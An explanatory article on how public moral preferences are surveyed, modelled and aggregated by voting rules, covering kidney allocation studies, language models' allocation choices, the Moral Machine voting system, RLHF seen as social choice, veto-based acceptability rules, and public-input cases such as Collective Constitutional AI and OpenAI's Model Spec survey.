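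People can also make the same choice for different reasons. One interview pair again compared a patient with a dependent and 10 years to gain with an obese patient who had no dependents and 20 years to gain. One interviewee chose the first patient because the extra decade could let a child grow up with a parent. Another chose the same patient because that patient had waited longer. A survey with enough varied pairs could separate these reasons, since it records both dependents and waiting time.

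Reasons that concern the same feature are harder to separate. Some interviewees counted heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested the patient would not look after the new kidney, and others because they thought patients should bear responsibility for past behaviour. Either reason gives drinking a negative weight, and the surveys mention only how much patients drank before diagnosis. The two groups might disagree about a patient who had since recovered from alcohol addiction, but a model fitted to the surveys could not predict this disagreement.

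Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered, and six were unsure of their judgements. One had said that working hours should not count, but later used them as a sign of quality of life. The interviews show reflection more directly than the repeated surveys do, because people explained what had changed their minds.

However, people's accounts of their reasons can be wrong. In the 404-person survey, those with the most stable answers tended to report using more features than their choices suggested. Some may have described how they thought they ought to decide. Interviews are best for finding which rules a model should allow for, and a longer series of choices can then test whether a person follows them.

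### Language models given the same patients

Designers might ask a language model who should get a kidney instead of surveying people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave questions from the earlier surveys to language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the human majority. They agreed with it less when the patients differed in their number of dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer.

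The models differed more from people when the choice required weighing several features. Across the eight types of patient from Freedman and colleagues' survey, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People favoured younger patients overall, but they ranked a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank above a 30-year-old heavy drinker who had had cancer.

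The human ranking is an average, though, so it can look more balanced than individual people's choices. If 60% of people always chose the younger patient and 40% always chose the lighter drinker, the group would appear to weigh both features although nobody in it did. Some of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees also settled hard cases on a single feature. Researchers would have to compare language models with individual people to find out whether the models are unusually rigid.

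The models also gave much more uniform answers than people did. When Dickerson and colleagues asked each model the same 14 questions 60 times, the models chose the less popular patient in 0.2 to 6% of answers, compared with 17% for people. The human figure reflects disagreement between people, while the models' figures come from asking the same system repeatedly. The researchers defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital would also use one system for many cases.

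A version with a coin-toss option gives better evidence about indecision, since any respondent can use it to express doubt. The models rarely chose it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often, did so much less than people. Replacing the coin toss with other options, such as asking for more information, made little difference. In Fetzer (2026), *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news story about the research, Hosseini suggests that people may be indecisive because they "don't want to accept agency".

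A machine that never chooses at random can turn a trivial difference between patients into a fixed disadvantage. For example, it might always give the kidney to a patient who has three drinks a week over one who has four, although most people in McElfresh and colleagues' surveys would have given both an equal chance.

Dickerson and colleagues tried to correct the models by training four smaller ones on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. After training, the best of them, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 77% of people's forced choices, up from 58% and about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The models also began to toss coins, but more than 60% of their tosses came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had tossed a coin.

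When people could choose to toss a coin, the decision tree and a small neural network predicted only 64 to 67% of answers, about as many as Qwen-3-14B, so the language models may not be the main problem. People toss coins for different reasons, and the training data included each patient's age, drinking and dependents but not why anyone had declined to choose.

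## The theory of combining moral preferences by voting

A preference model describes one person. A hospital or carmaker that consults the public ends up with thousands of such models and has to make one decision. Even when each person has a consistent view, the group may not. Suppose three people rank three policies for choosing between kidney patients:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
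|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Youngest | Longest wait | Most dependents |
| Ben | Longest wait | Most dependents | Youngest |
| Cara | Most dependents | Youngest | Longest wait |

Ana and Cara prefer "youngest" to "longest wait". Ana and Ben prefer "longest wait" to "most dependents". Ben and Cara prefer "most dependents" to "youngest". Whichever policy the group adopts, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. Social choice theorists call this a majority cycle.

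A chairperson could use the cycle to get any result by choosing the order of votes. If the group votes on "youngest" against "longest wait" and then puts the winner against "most dependents", "most dependents" wins. With a different order, another policy can win, although nobody's preferences have changed.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out his conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking:

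- The rule works whatever rankings people hold.
- The group ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order those two options.

The only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Most voting theorists respond by relaxing the last condition. That leaves many possible rules, and they can disagree badly. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options:

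| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head majorities, which form a cycle here. It drops the narrowest one (A over B), so B wins. Each rule has a reasonable rationale but produces a different winner, so a designer who puts a moral question to a vote partly settles it by choosing the rule.

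### A voting system for driverless cars

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* describes a working system that seems to avoid this choice. It has four steps:

1. **Collect.** The researchers took 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 players of the Moral Machine, about 14 each.
2. **Learn.** They fitted a preference model to each player's choices.
3. **Summarise.** They merged the 1.3 million models into one.
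4. **Aggregate.** When a car meets a dilemma, it uses the merged model to predict how the population would rank the available options, and applies a voting rule to those rankings.

A car has a split second to act, so people's moral preferences have to be combined in advance. The researchers meant the vote as a last resort, for cases in which the car could not avoid the dilemma and the law did not determine what to do.

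For the learning step they used the Thurstone–Mosteller model. An outcome has 23 features, such as how many elderly women it involves and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The usual weighted sum of these features gives the outcome's average utility. The utility a player attaches to it on a given occasion varies around that average along a bell curve. This gives:

chance of choosing A over B = Φ(average utility of A − average utility of B)

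Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a difference of 0 into a chance of 50%, 0.5 into 69% and 1 into 84%. It behaves much like the formula in the kidney studies. The researchers merged the models by averaging all the players' weights.

### Why the common voting rules agree

In the merged model, the option with the highest average utility wins or ties for first place under the Borda count and many other common voting rules. The proof uses a relation called swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that places A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. For example, if 20% of voters rank the options A, C, B, then no more than 20% can rank them B, C, A.

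If A swap-dominates B, a voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking will accept A whenever it accepts B. In the merged model, an option swap-dominates every option with a lower average utility. The car can therefore skip the vote, calculate one weighted sum for each option and pick the largest.

In the merged model, the Borda count's choices also stay consistent when the list of options changes, which is not true of the Borda count in general. Suppose one voter ranks five options x, u, v, y, w and another ranks them y, w, x, u, v. With four points for first place, three for second and so on down to none for last, x beats y by 6 points to 5. If u and v drop out, y beats x by 3 points to 2, although both voters had ranked u and v below x.

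All this agreement comes from the model's assumptions. The merged model treats the population as if everyone shared one set of average utilities and differed only by random variation, and such a population has no majority cycles. If Ana, Ben and Cara give their first, second and third choices scores of 2, 1 and 0, every policy averages 1. The merged model would then predict all six possible rankings equally often, including three that nobody holds. Averaging the weights removes their disagreement before any voting rule applies.

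In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) examined how far the result extends, using the requirement that a rule which accepts an option must also accept anything a majority likes at least as much. Several well-known rules fail this requirement when voters can hold any rankings. In models without cycles, many rules meet it and select the same best option. Fioravanti and colleagues see this as useful to designers, who could justify a machine's decision by citing the good properties of all these rules. But those properties would describe an election among simulated voters, and to claim them for the public, a designer would need evidence that real people's preferences have the structure the model assumes.

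### What the reported accuracy measures

In 3,000 test dilemmas, the merged model picked the same winner as a Borda count over the individual players' models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. Both sides of this comparison are models, so the figures show that merging loses little information if the individual models are right. Nobody knows how the 1.3 million players would have voted on these dilemmas.

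The individual models are probably rough, because the real players gave only about 14 answers each, for 23 features. The researchers tested the method on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With 10 features and 30 answers per voter, the fitted models produced the correct winner among five options 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, this fell to 74.6%. The researchers expect much of the error to cancel out across so many players, and they cite later work that improved predictions by assuming that players' weights come from a common distribution. Random errors do tend to cancel, but adding more players doesn't remove errors they share, such as those caused by the missing option to treat people equally.

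### How averaging treats minorities

The merging step also affects who gets their way. Suppose a dilemma turns on a single feature, whether the car protects its passenger or a pedestrian, and a positive weight favours the passenger. If 60% of people have a weight of +0.5 and 40% have a weight of −1.0, the mean is:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−1.0) = −0.1

The car protects the pedestrian, against the majority's preference. As in the kidney models, the minority's larger weight means that its choices are more consistent, not necessarily that it cares twice as much. People with a weight of 0.5 protect the passenger 69% of the time, while those with a weight of −1.0 protect the pedestrian 84% of the time. Averaging therefore gives more influence to people who answer consistently, even though someone who cares a great deal may answer inconsistently because they are tired.

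If 60% of the population has a weight of +1 and 40% has a weight of −1, the mean is +0.2 and the car always protects the passenger, against the minority's preference. A simple majority vote would give the same result. However, a fleet of cars makes this decision many times, so it could in principle side with the minority in some cases.

Most dilemmas involve several features, so a minority will usually win some of them. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, calculated how many. They imagined a majority and a minority, each with uniform preferences, and treated each group's weights as an arrow. The angle between the arrows measures how far the groups disagree: at 90 degrees they dispute half of all random dilemmas, and at 180 degrees they dispute all of them. All the arrows have the same length, so neither group gains influence by answering more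 steadily. The average arrow lies between the two, nearer the majority's, and:

minority's share of disputes won = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

The formula gives these results for minorities of two sizes:

| Angle between groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 39% | 18% |
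| 90° | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 120° | 67% | 34% | 12% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% | 6% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When preferences are averaged, a minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. This result assumes two uniform groups, which real populations don't have, but Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem would persist if people within each group also differed.

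### Exaggeration and the alternatives to averaging

People who understand the averaging can exploit it. When the groups' arrows are at 90 degrees, a 40% minority wins 37% of disputes if everyone reports honestly. But the majority could report an arrow tilted about 42 degrees from its true one, away from the minority's. The average would then match the majority's true preferences exactly, and the minority would win no disputes. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever the two groups reach a stable pair of strategies, the majority wins every dispute. With a 40% minority, no stable pair exists once the angle between the arrows reaches about 138 degrees, so one group or the other always has a reason to change its report.

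Moral Machine players had little reason to exaggerate their preferences in what looked like a game, but taxi companies and cycling groups would have much more reason to do so if they were consulted about a real fleet of self-driving cars.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example of how the median can resist exaggeration. Someone thinks a chatbot's answer deserves 3 out of 10 but expects two other people to give it 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, while a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, closer to what this person wants. The median is 6 either way. But the median is worse than the average for minorities. Feffer and colleagues show that if a designer takes the median of each weight separately, the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

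Another option is to pick one person at random and use that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying, and a 20% minority has a 20% chance of deciding. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else. One draw for a whole fleet would give the minority all of the decisions or none, while a new draw for each dilemma would share them out but make the cars inconsistent. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula can reconcile conflicting values by itself, and recommend also giving people ways to discuss their differences.

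### The voting rule hidden in chatbot training

Companies often train language models on human ratings, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The company uses these choices to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

The usual method of pooling raters' choices treats the raters as imperfect judges of a single correct ordering. Conitzer and colleagues point out that when raters hold different values, pooling their choices amounts to an election under a voting rule that nobody openly chose.

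*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula rank answers by their Borda scores, given unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer. Reward models usually use this formula, which Freedman and colleagues also used to score kidney patients. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. Training adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards put the answers in the same order as their Borda scores.

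The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This may suit a chatbot that serves everyone, though critics say it rewards bland answers.

### Near-copies and tidied data

The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies of an option, which voting theorists call clones. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the company then adds a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B. The table shows how often each answer wins against a random alternative.

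| Answer | Before the paraphrase | After the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 70% |
| Paraphrase of B | | 20% |

B now gets the highest reward because it wins all its comparisons with its own paraphrase. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, so the problem could easily arise in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Someone still has to define how similar two answers must be to count as close.

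Many developers also replace divided opinions with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model, so a 60–40 split counts the same as a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the method into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and the paraphrase wins none, so this step changes the winner back to A.

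The next stage of training can magnify small differences. In the standard theory, it multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how hard the company pushes for high rewards. If β is 20 and one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other answer grows about sevenfold. A narrow preference among raters can therefore lead to users seeing the same answer nearly every time.

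### When training overrides agreement or misses strong feelings

A real reward model can't learn a separate score for every possible answer, so it has to calculate scores from features of the answers. This can violate even the simplest condition in Arrow's list. Suppose a reward model can use only an answer's length, and every rater ranks a 200-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 110-word answer third. The 200-word answer is much longer than the two answers it beats, so the model fits the rankings best by giving longer answers higher scores. It then scores the 110-word answer above the 100-word one, although every rater prefers the 100-word answer.

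Real reward models use far richer features, but Ge and others proved that the problem is general for models that score answers with a weighted sum of fixed features. With any of a broad family of training methods, such a model can score one answer higher even when everyone prefers the other. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to more complex models. These proofs show that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen.

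Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. If 60% of raters slightly prefer A and 40% find it deeply offensive, the company may see the same 60–40 split as when everyone's preference is mild. Gölz and others calculated how much average satisfaction this missing information could lose a company in the worst case. The loss depends on η, which measures how reliably raters choose the answer they like more. For large η, the best answer could be at least about η times as satisfying as the one that standard training selects. With only one comparison from each rater, no method can guarantee a ratio below about η/2.

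A method called Nash learning from human feedback provides that guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat, on average, in head-to-head votes, instead of scoring each answer individually. If one answer beats all the others, as A does in the paraphrase example, it gets all the probability. In a cycle like that of Ana, Ben and Cara, each option gets a third. Exact copies don't affect the result, but nearly identical answers can.

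Asking each rater for more information would also help. With one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one evenly divided into two opposing camps, because both produce a 50–50 split. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish them. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strong their preferences are.

Some researchers prefer to preserve the disagreement. In 2025, Halpern and others fitted a small set of reward models that together reproduce the disagreements among raters. A chatbot could use such a set to present several answers or to vary its answers between users. This works better for chatbots, which can explain both sides of a dispute, than for cars, which have to take a single action.

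Conitzer and colleagues suggest making the vote explicit. A jury would rank the answers, and the company would combine the rankings with an openly chosen rule and train the model on the result. Arrow's theorem would still apply, but outsiders could see the rule and argue about it.

### Voting on what is acceptable

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should accept at all, whereas the methods above all look for the best one. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones they approve of. The result can include all of the options, some or none, and someone else later chooses among the accepted ones.

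The simplest method is an approval threshold, which accepts every option that, say, at least half the voters approve of. Each option's result depends only on its own approvals, so adding or removing other options doesn't change it. But the method can't distinguish scattered, mild disapproval from a minority's shared, intense objections.

To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues propose the disapproval veto core. A group of voters can block an option if every member disapproves of it and:

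share of options that all members prefer to it > 1 − (group's share of voters)

Suppose ten people are considering five rules for driverless cars near schools, and three of them disapprove of the same rule and rank it last. All three prefer the other four rules, which are 0.8 of the total. A group can block a rule if this share is greater than one minus the group's share of the voters, which is 0.7 for a group of three. The three can therefore block the rule even if the other seven approve of it. A group of two could not block its last choice, because 0.8 would only equal the limit.

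A weakness of the veto core is that it can accept options that almost nobody likes. If all ten people disapproved of all five rules and ranked them in the same order, their first choice would still pass. Dong and colleagues therefore propose an approval-weighted version, which compares the objectors with the people who approve of the option. A group of objectors can block it if:

(members of the group) / (people who approve of the option) > 1 − (share of options that all members prefer to it)

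The ratio of two objectors to eight supporters is now 2/8, or 0.25, which exceeds the limit of 0.2, so the objectors can block the rule they rank last. The table shows how many of the five rules a group could block if its members ranked them identically and disapproved of them all, while everyone else approved of them all.

| Objectors out of ten | Veto core | Approval-weighted version |
|---|---|---|
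| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 |

The approval-weighted version never accepts an option that fewer than half the voters approve of. It only slightly increases the power of small minorities, since 100 like-minded objectors among 1,000 voters could block about 11% of the options, compared with 10% under the original. Doubling everyone's veto power would also guarantee majority approval, but those 100 people could then block 20%. With doubling, a blocked option could also become acceptable when another person who disapproves of it joins the vote, because the newcomer makes the original objectors a smaller share of the electorate and may not rank the options as they do.

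Dong and colleagues also think society should reject an option when a clearly better one is available. They add another filter, which rejects any option without unanimous approval if at least one option has it. This partly brings back the search for the best option, since an option with 95% approval would fail merely because another had 100%.

### Tests on five datasets

The team compared the methods on 600 simulated elections and four sets of elections built from real people's answers. The table's third column counts elections in which a 50% approval threshold accepted an option that a minority could block under the veto core. The last column counts elections in which the veto core accepted an option with less than 50% approval.

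| Source of the votes | Elections | Threshold failed the minority | Veto core failed the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of AI answers to ethical prompts | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Surveys about political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney survey by Keswani and colleagues | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The threshold also failed a minority in 115 of the simulated elections. In the political surveys, the least popular option that the veto core accepted typically had only 4% approval. The approval-weighted version cannot fail in either way, by definition, so the useful finding is how often the simpler methods fail on realistic opinions.

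At least one option had unanimous approval in 175 of the elections about AI answers and in all 60 based on the Moral Machine. The approval-weighted version usually accepted other options as well, but the further filter removed almost all of these in some datasets. In the kidney elections, the combined method accepted about one patient in a hundred.

The kidney and Moral Machine results are weak evidence of what people would accept, because nobody in those surveys marked anything as acceptable. In the kidney elections, the team counted a simulated patient as approved if the weights a participant had reported for eight features gave that patient a positive score. The Moral Machine "voters" were 137 countries, and the options were randomly generated policies. In some versions, the team assumed that each country approved of its favourite 20%, 30% or 40% of the policies. The ratings of AI answers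 are closer to real consent, since people could flag an answer as unacceptable, but the team treated every unflagged answer as approved.

The analysis also assumes that people vote honestly. The approval-weighted version can reject every option, which is acceptable for a review board but not for a car about to crash, because the car has to take some action.

Whoever writes the list of options can also weaken a minority's veto by adding clones, without changing anyone's vote. Suppose someone adds a near-copy of the rule that the three objectors wanted to block, making six rules in total, and the objectors rank the two versions last. They prefer five of the six rules (0.83) to the version they like least, so they can still block it. But they prefer only four of the six (0.67) to the other version, which passes because 0.67 is below the limit of 0.7. The approval-weighted veto would block both,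 but if another near-copy were added, one of the three versions would pass.

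## Case reports of systems and rules designed with public input

Nobody had to act on most of the votes described so far. But a few organisations have asked people how to design a system that the organisation was building, or have set rules that companies must follow.

### A food charity whose supporters vote by model

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. On a busy day, each dispatcher has to find recipients for more than 100 donations. They often chose whichever organisation was convenient or came to mind, and 20% of the organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more fairly, but staff didn't know how much extra driving this would justify.

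*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent designing an algorithm with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The options differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and a few other factors. The researchers fitted a preference model to each person's answers, using the same formula as the Moral Machine voting system. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, saw where the two models disagreed, and picked the one that represented them better. Ten picked the fitted model and five their own rules.

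Writing rules and comparing pairs could bring out different priorities in the same person. One staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote rules but short trips when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She kept the fitted model because she found it more realistic. A manager at a recipient organisation kept his own rules, although they predicted only 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

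When a donation arrives, all 23 models rank the eligible organisations and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one of the participants who discussed the weighting wanted some groups to have more votes than others. On average they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three staff members shared the 46%, so each of their models counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's. The dispatcher sees the top 12 organisations, along with how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

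To check the result, Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already allocated in 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, from 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
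| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, with slightly shorter trips. The simulation accounted for opening hours and the types of food each organisation handled, but assumed that the chosen organisation would accept the food and that a volunteer would make the trip. Dispatchers can't rely on either, so the real improvement might be smaller. Lee and colleagues planned a field trial but had not yet run one.

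### Driving rules that exclude age

Officials can also set a moral rule without asking the public. In June 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules for driverless cars. The transport ministry had appointed its 14 members, who came from law, philosophy, theology, engineering, consumer protection and industry. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission. The ninth rule prohibits a car in an unavoidable crash from distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.

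The commission justified this by appeal to human dignity, which the German constitution protects. It drew on a 2006 ruling in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects to save others. By the same reasoning, a car may not sacrifice an old person on the grounds that a child's life is worth more. The commission accepted, however, that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable, for example if it lowered everyone's risk in advance.

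The commission reported 16 months before the Moral Machine results appeared, so it was not overruling the players' preference for sparing the young, although its rule is often contrasted with that preference. The public may not disagree with the rule either, since most people in Bigman and Gray's surveys chose equal treatment when that was an option. Even if most Germans wanted cars to favour children, the commission's argument would be unaffected, because constitutional rights are meant to hold against majorities.

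In 2021 the German parliament added to the Road Traffic Act the principle that when a driverless car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, its accident-avoidance system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. Crashes of this kind are too rare to show whether manufacturers comply, so an inspector would have to check whether the software uses characteristics such as age at all.

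Guidance from the European Commission moved further away from choosing between victims. In 2020 an expert group chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, published 20 non-binding recommendations on driverless vehicles. The group doubted that regulators could specify exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. It recommended judging a car's behaviour in such a crash by whether it follows from how the car distributes risk in ordinary traffic. It also suggested that cars might have to behave differently around cyclists and pedestrians to give them the same protection as other road users. This would let a car consider how exposed people are without ranking their lives.

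### A chatbot constitution written by the public

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI. In the original version, the company writes a list of principles, known as a constitution, and a language model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. These judgements replace many of the human ratings used in ordinary chatbot training.

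In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried Constitutional AI with principles from the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that 1,002 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, for example that an AI should be respectful. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, leaving 275.

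Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then scored each statement:

group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A contains two-thirds of the participants. If 95% of group A and 70% of group B support a statement, it has 87% support overall but scores only 0.67. If 86% of each group support a second statement, it scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would be included, although slightly fewer people agree with it.

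According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The formula stops the larger group from simply outvoting the smaller one, but it protects only minorities that vote differently enough to form their own group. People with a rare disability, for instance, would probably be scattered across both groups, where the other members could outvote them.

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, so that the training would be comparable. The cut-off therefore did not reflect a view about how much agreement a principle needs. After merging similar statements, the researchers had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023).

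The public's document and Anthropic's overlapped in about half of their concepts. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It was also more likely than Anthropic's to describe good behaviour rather than behaviour to avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, age and race. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored slightly better on harmlessness, a difference that was only just statistically significant. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while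 the other declined to answer.

The public model was also slightly worse at reproducing Americans' political opinions, whether conservative or liberal, probably because it refused to take sides more often, as its principles on impartiality would suggest. People evidently want a chatbot to say different things about politics than they would say themselves.

None of these tests directly measured whether the models followed their constitutions. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Lower bias is consistent with the public's principles, but nobody has shown that those principles caused it.

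The public model remained an experiment, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models.

### OpenAI's survey of its Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The company had earlier given grants to ten teams to develop democratic methods for governing AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the teams found that public views changed often, much as individual answers did in the kidney surveys.

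OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained their rankings. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with participants' rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

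The researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the first, a language model suggested new wording and kept it if rankings based on the revised document came closer to the participants' rankings. In the second, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported each one. The researcher picked up subtler points. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

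OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) shows that one adopted change reworded the guidance on political content. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company did not follow participants' wishes on tailored political content and erotica. The risks that reviewers considered included large-scale political persuasion targeted at individuals. Someone ranking four answers to one prompt has no reason to think about what happens when millions of people can make the same request. The reviewers therefore had information that the participants lacked, but they also worked for a company with a commercial interest in the outcome.

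OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It measured agreement between people and the Model Spec, but not how a model behaved after the changes.

### Current constitutions and specifications

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution, which it uses at several stages of training. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including law professors, a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One reviewer, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, pointed out that Anthropic has been open that its authority does not flow "from the governed". The blogger thezvi adds in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document doesn't specify who has to approve changes to it.

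Anthropic has also consulted far more people than it did in 2023, but on a different subject. Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries described how they use AI and what they hope for and fear from it, according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) and *Societal Impacts*. The company says its research on users feeds into changes in Claude's behaviour. However, these users did not vote on principles, and outsiders cannot easily connect their answers to any particular change.

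In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and respect for people's autonomy. It invited the public to comment on the values and the trade-offs between them, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Commenters are self-selected, and they are responding to a text the company has already written.

These documents shape products that a great many people use, but only part of that influence can be traced to the public. The clearest examples are the disability principle in Claude 3 and the changes to the Model Spec after the 2025 survey. Even in these cases, changing the text does not guarantee that the model will behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the October version, and Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic told the Harvard audience that Claude does not always follow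 its constitution.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a more formal role for the public in the United States. After three months of training, 100 randomly selected citizens would choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public. A company would have to train its model on one of the three to qualify for certain federal contracts.

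### Who took part and who decided

| Case | Who was left out | Who set the questions | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food deliveries | The people who eat the food | Researchers, after interviews with those involved | The dispatcher |
| German driving rules | The general public | The ministry and its commission | Parliament |
| Public constitution | Americans unfamiliar with generative AI, and everyone abroad | Researchers and participants | Anthropic |
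| OpenAI's survey | People who don't read English | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The public constitution had the most representative sample, which matched American adults on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, because the survey company did not track it. The food project's sample was the least representative. All but one of the participants were white, the other was Asian, and most of those who answered the demographic questions were graduates. But they knew the service, while a random sample of Pittsburgh residents would have known little about how far volunteers are willing to drive.

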